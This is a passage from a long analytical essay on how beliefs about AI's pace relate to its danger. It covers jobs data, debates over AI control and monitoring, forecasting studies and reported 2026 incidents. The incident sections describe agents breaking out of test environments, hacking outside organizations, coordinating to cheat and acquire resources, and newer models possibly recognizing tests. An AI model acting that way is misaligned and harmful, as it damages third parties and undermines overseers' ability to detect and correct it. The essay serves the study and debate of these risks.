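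0.14 × 0.30 ≈ 4%.

That averages about 0.7 points a year over the six years from 2024, close to the 0.8-point gap between the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario (3.3%) and their overall forecast (2.5%).

The calculation counts only the hours people spend using AI, so it leaves out work that AI does alone. If companies move from assistants to agents that finish jobs without supervision, hours of use could stay low while output rises quickly.

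Low use also fits Cotra's account, in which ordinary firms see little effect from AI until late. Low adoption figures therefore can't refute her view, but a steady spread through hospitals, schools and government offices would count against a sudden change.

A third reading is that AI isn't yet as capable as its test scores suggest. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training makes little sense if developers are close to building an AI that learns as people do. If models need separate training for each program, firms may be slow to use them because the models still lack skills they need. Patel was then "moderately bearish in the short term", but said in November 2026 that AI would match the best experts in every field by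 2030.

### Young workers' jobs

If AI has affected employment, the effect is clearest among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), they put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

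Studies from other countries make the cause less certain. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. According to Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found declines in Denmark like the American ones, but firms' use of generative AI didn't explain them.

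If AI caused the decline, firms that use it should have cut young workers' jobs more than firms that don't, so the Danish result is the most direct challenge to that idea. It isn't decisive, because employees can use AI on their own, and a firm might stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people later. The Canadian result suggests that at least part of the fall in youth hiring has another cause.

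People who expect rapid change can treat the gap as an early warning, because firms can leave junior posts empty more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. People who expect slow change can reply that nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, the effect is still confined to one age group and total employment has held up. Both views fit the data so far. Evidence that the gap was spreading to older workers would support the first view, while the second would gain support if the gap closed as AI kept improving.

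AI Frontiers suggests another test, which is to compare the wages of copywriters, whose work AI can already do, with those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople. If only the copywriters' pay falls, AI is still limited to easier tasks, but if pay gaps shrink across many occupations faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving into harder ones. In May 2026, those gaps weren't shrinking. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study had also found that wages in the sectors most exposed to AI hadn't fallen, even though employment there had lagged behind the rest of the economy.

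## Whether very capable AI can be kept under control

Slow adoption protects people only if they use the extra time to find and correct AI's faults. Barnett and his co-founders expect that developers can correct AI one version at a time, which would make gradual progress reassuring. It would be much less reassuring if the first serious failure is final, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

Suppose developers need six months to find and fix a batch of faults, and each round removes half of those that remain. If five years pass between the first AI that can do real damage and the first that could resist correction, developers have time for ten rounds. The share of faults left is then

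0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%.

If developers have only six months, they can complete one round of fixes, and half the faults remain. Two people can therefore agree about how faulty AI is and how well developers fix it, but still disagree greatly about the danger because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

The calculation assumes that faults show up while AI is still weak. A scheming AI could get through all ten rounds by behaving well.

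### Optimists who counted on gradual progress

Some optimists have said that their confidence depends on how fast AI advances. AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* collects 2019 conversations with people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) discusses five of these people: the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the economist Robin Hanson, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. All five seemed to expect a takeoff without sudden jumps.

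Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up. He expected AI failures that humanity could survive to come before any that it couldn't. He called slow takeoff "definitely a crux", and said he would be pretty worried if developers jumped from an AI twice as capable as a human to one 10,000 times as capable. Gleave and Christiano also mentioned people fixing problems along the way, and Gleave added that companies would have to solve some safety problems just to make useful products.

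This is direct evidence that some people are calm about AI partly because they expect it to develop gradually. It comes from a handful of people AI Impacts chose for their optimism, so it doesn't show how common this reasoning is. Pace wasn't their only reason. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he and three of the others were also relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk.

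Shah meant that progress would be gradual, not necessarily slow, but developers also need time at each step to notice what has gone wrong. Someone who shares Shah's reasoning but comes to expect the steps in very quick succession has much less reason for optimism, even if every step is small.

Bergal identified a second disagreement, about how developers behave. Her impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected developers to patch over a problem and put the AI back into use, while the optimists expected them to stop and correct it. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge this than safety researchers. Gleave had doubts because he thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results and paid less attention to reliability than aeronautical engineers, whose early designs still have accidents. Shah and Christiano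 both said that seeing how institutions dealt with real problems could change their minds.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI can be controlled doesn't depend on developers giving it good goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes two extreme forms of control. One is to rely on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI. The other is to have a person approve every action, which is so slow that the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the many methods in between. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Monitors can alert a person when the system behaves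 oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Designers can make its actions reversible, or have simpler, more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones.

Many of these methods come from ordinary computer security. One is the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* compares this to a new employee's key, which might open one office but not the others. Similarly, some coding agents run on a separate virtual machine so they can't affect anything outside it.

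Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, since a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the field, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its license. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market did not work this way for social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. The market therefore rewards safety only where people can see who caused the harm.

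They also acknowledge that their case is conditional, since control is much easier if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in one ending of *AI 2027*. But he thinks these methods would fail against an AI far more capable than its overseers.

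Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the people who might attack your computer into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. Ordinary security works because your spam filter isn't plotting against you, most attackers have limited resources, and hackers can't overturn the legal system that protects you. An intelligence agency can't assume any of this about its rivals, so it also has to make sure its own staff are loyal. Alexander thinks alignment serves the same purpose for AI.

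People can sometimes control someone more capable than themselves. A company can stop an employee who is cleverer than every manager from emptying its bank account, for example by requiring two signatures on each payment. But that protection depends on the second signer being independent. Two copies of one AI model might both sign, and AI agents have already worked together against their developers' wishes. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest where AI systems supervise one another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of supervision, and people will need it more as the amount of work to check grows.

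Some readers accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its safety. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but calls the idea that control needs no technical breakthrough "deeply wrong". The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but is much more worried about hackers and terrorists using AI. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Defense against misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and want governments to invest in protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, because it doesn't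 need anyone to adopt it either.

### What the 2026 incidents involved

Until 2026, people argued about losing control of AI mostly on the basis of thought experiments and laboratory tests. That changed when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into outside organizations' systems.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated with one another before the attack.

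Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they tried to conceal what they did.

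In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and in all of these tests the Claude models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have, so we can't use this rate to estimate how often a released model would do the same.

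The time it took to discover the incidents matters as much as how often they happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth dated from January, but staff identified it only in August, when they were preparing material for METR and came across transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It took about seven months to find the January incident, and no one could start correcting its cause until then. In *AI 2027*, AI takes about six months to go from the best coder to the best AI researcher.

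Safeguards can have hidden faults too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters.

### Safe because it is weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. The company thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it already knew about a model's misalignment, or if the misalignment appeared only in certain situations. It thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model was misaligned throughout and nobody knew, a case it considered very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is the kind of jump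 that would worry Shah.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but for a less comforting reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

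An AI may be safe because it can't cause a catastrophe, because people would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. Only the first reason weakens automatically as AI improves. If AI is safe today mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, someone who expects it to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 has to believe the other protections will be ready within about a year to expect AI to stay safe. Someone who expects that in 2060 can assume people will have decades to build them. These two people could therefore accept all of METR's review and still differ in how much they fear AI.

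This gives people a good reason, not just a social one, to link their beliefs about speed and danger. It may also partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated a much higher risk of catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress.

The review doesn't show that the safeguards would fail against a stronger model, since a weak model hardly tests them. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders can examine a model's internal workings. But they expect capabilities to keep rising, so they can't rely on models staying weak. On their view, the safeguards have to provide the protection, and METR didn't find that they were providing most of it yet.

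It may also be hard to tell when AI is no longer too weak to cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders are in a worse position to judge because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's related assessment of AI research.

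### Two readings of the same events

To someone who sees AI as normal technology, the incidents look like faults that people found and began to fix. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four cases. The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI in September. METR's president testified at the hearing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

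Pessimists emphasize how late the response came. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and by their account the public learned in August that the situation was much worse than the first announcements implied. They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. If agents that people could still shut down did this for weeks, more capable ones might do it until people could no longer stop them.

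Events so far support Shah's expectation that AI would fail in survivable ways first. The slowdowns in training also count against the prediction that developers would patch over problems and carry on. But the claim that control isn't particularly hard looks weaker than it did in 2025, because leading companies failed at basic isolation and at least one took months to notice. A defender of the claim can answer that engineers know how to prevent configuration mistakes. That is true, but they would have to do so consistently while the models improve.

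Testing later models could help decide between the two readings, but the first result is ambiguous. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or just better at recognizing a test. Cotra sees the same problem with the companies' own alignment benchmarks, since training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

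Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, because a model is less likely to respond to real work as if it were a test. If serious incidents in real work became rarer as models grew more capable, and developers found the remaining ones within days, the faults would look like those of any other technology. The pessimists' reading would be more likely if incidents became rarer only in tests, or if victims and outside investigators kept finding them before developers did.

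An independent review would also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view if it judged a model capable of causing a catastrophe but still rated the risk low because of the safeguards around it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably remain unconvinced, since nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over and see whether it does.

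## Whether argument and evidence bring the two sides closer

A test can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand what each result would mean. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such tests by paying people who disagreed sharply about existential catastrophe from AI to argue with one another for eight weeks. Psychologists call this method adversarial collaboration. Opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

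*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate between eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The two groups debated on an online forum and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

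The arguments hardly changed anyone's estimate. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Much of even this small change was therefore due to news from outside the discussion.

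Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the long run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI. Misunderstanding is the least likely explanation, because at the end each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have, though some people in each group still felt misunderstood. The organizers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the result shows little about how a newcomer would respond to the same arguments.

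### Powerful AI by 2100, humans in charge until 2450

The groups agreed about how capable AI will become this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Both groups then estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens and have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

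The sceptics expected several centuries between very capable AI and a world that AI controls. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would gain physical skills more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. The sceptics' reasons are close to those Narayanan and Kapoor give for expecting slow change.

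The two groups' agreement about capability leaves room for very different views on timing, because "by 2100" covers both 2030 and 2099. Their forecasts for the nearer future of the economy did not overlap. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than any concerned participant that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median sceptic gave 2%, and the median concerned participant gave 43%.

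The groups disagreed less when they looked further ahead. Participants estimated when AI might first cause one of several very bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When a very bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
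| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Going by these figures, many of the sceptics think the danger is real but distant. One, identified by the alias James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

The table doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction, because it combines extinction with outcomes people could survive. For extinction that an AI causes on purpose before 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. Forecasts for 3023 are also little more than guesses, as many participants said. But the pattern suggests that the timing of change matters more to this disagreement than the timing of capability.

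### Evidence due by 2030

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For the best ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how much it would change the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe.

The question that would bring the most pairs of opponents closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in realistic conditions. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

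Two participants show how small the effect would be. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would leave them 30.3 points apart. If METR didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their views gives about a 22% chance of a positive finding, so

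expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That gap is about 5% smaller than the one they started with. All of the narrowing comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the concerned person becomes less worried. An alarming finding would push the two further apart.

Sceptics who think the risk is very low must also think that any test is unlikely to raise their estimate much, although a surprising result still could. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

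One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The answer already seems to be yes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics had given such a result a 20% chance, and the concerned group had given it 10%.

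The participants' own estimates, though, suggest that the proof should barely change their view of the risk. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% and about 24%. A famous result can be strong evidence that AI is advancing quickly and still have little effect on how dangerous people think it is.

Another question was whether developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million and had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The break-ins of 2026 may partly answer it. They fit that description of power-seeking, but it is unclear whether stopping the agents counts as disabling the system. The METR question still looks open, because METR's October review of Anthropic's models relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

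Some popular subjects turned out not to matter. For example, American economic growth above 4% a year until 2030 would not change either group's median estimate. Ten participants thought a year of 15% growth by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought of lower risk, and four saw no connection. The eight reasoned that people can't get that much useful work out of AI unless they can control it.

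People may not know what would change their minds. Participants first spent about ten minutes considering whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if AI caused both. When they spent about an hour on the same question, the median fell to 17%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates that spring because of political attention to AI.

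Of the possible events by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the typical superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such changes as a sign of new evidence, not as a reason to conform. Even so, evidence that persuades one group's experts may never reach the other group. Superforecasters on the institute's later panel have raised their ratings of AI's importance, but those ratings don't measure danger.

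### What the arguments turn on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze a much larger set of arguments, taken from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, which has had hundreds of guests since 2018. The models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

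The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions, and added any that a speaker had left unstated. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They looked for "root" differences, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root differences |
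|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two columns differ because speakers disagree more about some types of claim than others. They mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what. They use many facts but seldom dispute them, and they disagree less about what would be good or bad than you would expect from the number of value claims they make. In the debate about jobs, forecasts make up 47.8% of the root differences.

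Both sides of the debate about extinction make arguments about speed. Pessimists often argue that technology outpaces human oversight, while optimists often argue that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as an example. LeCun compares AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. The models found seven differences between them, three of which were roots:

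- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance

According to the models, the other four differences all depend on whether progress is gradual, which would mean that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about control largely because they disagree about pace. This is doubtful, because Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually and still argue that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. The two forecasts the models contrast are also compatible, since AI could advance gradually and modify itself as it did so.

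Human reviewers didn't check how the models classified the differences. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written. Classification can also be subjective. The models labeled the dispute about countermeasures a disagreement over facts, but it could as easily count as one over forecasts.

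The comparison also ignores dates. An optimist speaking in 2018 and a pessimist speaking in 2026 were talking about very different AI, which may explain some of their differences. The guests also all appeared on one podcast, and many came from the technology industry, so they may share values that other people don't. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but facts or values could be the main source of disagreement only if the comparison contained a great many errors of one kind.

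Koçak and colleagues think that accumulating evidence can reduce disagreements about forecasts and causes, but that disagreements about values need negotiation. Participants in the 2023 study disagreed mostly about forecasts of what AI would do, but they expected seven years of evidence to narrow the gap only slightly.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Many of the differences in the 2023 study came from assumptions that participants held before they considered AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they wanted exceptional evidence for an event as sudden as human extinction. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. They would find it surprising if people went on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

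These starting points can turn the same uncertainty into opposite forecasts. Suppose five things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50% chance. The probability of extinction is then

0.5^5 ≈ 3%.

Suppose instead that humanity survives only if five things go right, each with a 50% chance. The probability of survival is then about 3%, and the probability of extinction about 97%. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

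Both calculations are too simple. The steps are usually connected. For example, a government that reacts well to one AI accident will probably react well to the next. There may also be several routes to disaster or safety. Multiplying the chances as if the steps were independent makes any outcome that needs many steps look less likely than it is.

The concerned group's argument that many things must go right may be the only one the sceptics didn't fully absorb. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group put it first in its list of its own best arguments, but the sceptics left it out when they described that list.

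Another reader thought the concerned side bears the burden of proof because it predicts a break with history. On this view, concerned people rely on long theoretical arguments because they have no precedent to cite, not because they like them. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign.

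The warning is fair, but those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics because they expected slow change. The comparison with other species also has problems, because no mammal designed humans, trained them or could switch them off. One concerned participant lowered their risk estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose. Blake asked who would try to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI could destroy people as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else.

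People's starting assumptions should matter less as direct evidence builds up. In early 2023, people had to rely mostly on theory and analogy. They now have records of AI agents breaking into real systems, and of developers finding and stopping those agents.

### Whether a middle position can hold

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lack of agreement to the two sides' different worldviews. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values, all of which reinforce one another. Each side's view can therefore seem almost obvious to the people who hold it, even though the two views contradict each other.

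They therefore doubt that combining claims from *AI 2027* with claims from their own essay would produce a good compromise, because the result might be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong.

Some combinations of views are inconsistent, such as believing both that outside limits would slow down any AI, however capable, and that a superintelligence would remove those limits within months. But many mixed views are consistent because they involve different speeds in different areas. Derek Thompson accepts slow change in the job market but still fears hackers who use AI. Scott Alexander expects slow diffusion but much faster progress in AI research.

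Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety. The overlap between the clusters in Field's survey also suggests that most people's views are less tightly linked than those in the two famous essays.

In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the second point. A forecaster can therefore be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how it will affect society, and the two camps disagree about how closely the second follows from the first.

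Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the camps disagree about the present, especially about how fast AI is spreading. The podcast guests seldom disputed facts, but they were arguing about extinction, where adoption figures rarely come up. Better measurement could help with disagreements about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

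The two teams have found that they agree on some points. In November 2025, Asterisk published a statement that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote jointly with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They supported more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government.

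The common ground is an overlap between two worldviews, not a position halfway between them. Both sides can call alignment unsolved, even though Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving it. The agreement about strong AGI matters more, because it makes much of the dispute depend on whether such a system is possible soon. It also makes news about capabilities more important than Narayanan and Kapoor usually think it is. Neither side has to change its mind to support the policies they share, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such policies more important than shared beliefs.

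### People who changed their minds about speed

If expecting fast progress makes people afraid, those who come to expect it should become more worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, both fit this pattern. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a few decades. The shorter end of that range worried him most, because it might leave too little time to prepare.

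Bengio directly links the speed of AI progress to its danger, but Hinton had also come to think that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, since thousands of copies can share whatever one of them learns. That idea is a reason both to expect advanced AI sooner and to fear it more, so Hinton's earlier dates need not have caused his greater fear. LeCun saw the same systems as his two fellow prizewinners and did not change his mind about the dates or the danger.

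People can also become more or less afraid of AI without changing how fast they expect it to progress. The concerned participants who lowered their risk estimates in 2023 because of political attention to AI did so without expecting slower progress. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because he thought his research had led to a way to build AI without dangerous goals of its own.

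The most recent prominent change in forecast is Dwarkesh Patel's. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in the essay "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how fast it had advanced in mathematics. Mathematical results are evidence of what AI can do, but almost no evidence of what goals it will have. Someone who expects AI to advance sooner because of them therefore has reason to be more afraid only if they think the extra years would have made AI safer.

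Ege Erdil has also moved his forecasts earlier, but the argument he and his co-founders make for automating all work doesn't depend on automation coming late. Someone who accepts that argument has reason to welcome faster automation.

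## How history, careers and group loyalties tie the beliefs together

Erdil and his co-founders welcome fast automation, and for decades that was the usual attitude among people who expected thinking machines soon. In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years to develop, after which machines would deal with all the problems of science and people would no longer have to work. Muehlhauser (2016) collected this and other early predictions in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

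A few people did connect rapid AI progress with danger. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He asked whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived. But over the next decade, the best-known forecaster of rapid progress was hopeful.

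### One forecast, two conclusions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but expects the next one to take over and improve faster. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that the pace of change was doubling about every decade. If we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, the 21st century would bring

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) ≈ 20,000

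years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. He opened *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by promising $40 trillion to readers who understood it, and added that he was serious.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted Kurzweil's forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that by 2030 people could probably build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and perhaps a robot intelligent enough to copy itself and replace us. He also feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule), because something that copies itself can spread after a single mistake, while a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent decades trying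 to make software reliable, and thought people overestimated their ability to design things.

Joy's fear of nanotechnology clearly depended on how soon he expected it to work. He had read about its dangers in a book in the 1980s and raised them at a conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that it wouldn't work any time soon, and he turned to other things. In 1999, another physicist told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Joy went back to the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

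Speed doesn't explain why Joy and Kurzweil disagreed, though. Kurzweil shared Joy's concerns and often defended his forecasts against people who thought such technologies impossible. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That allows for an extinction risk of almost 50%, twice the median estimate of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, so the most famous optimist of the time may have been more worried than they are.

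They differed over the remedy. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous fields. Kurzweil replied that giving them up would deny treatments to the sick and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He preferred narrower limits, such as not building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He was somewhat reassured by the example of computer viruses, because he estimated that they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good.

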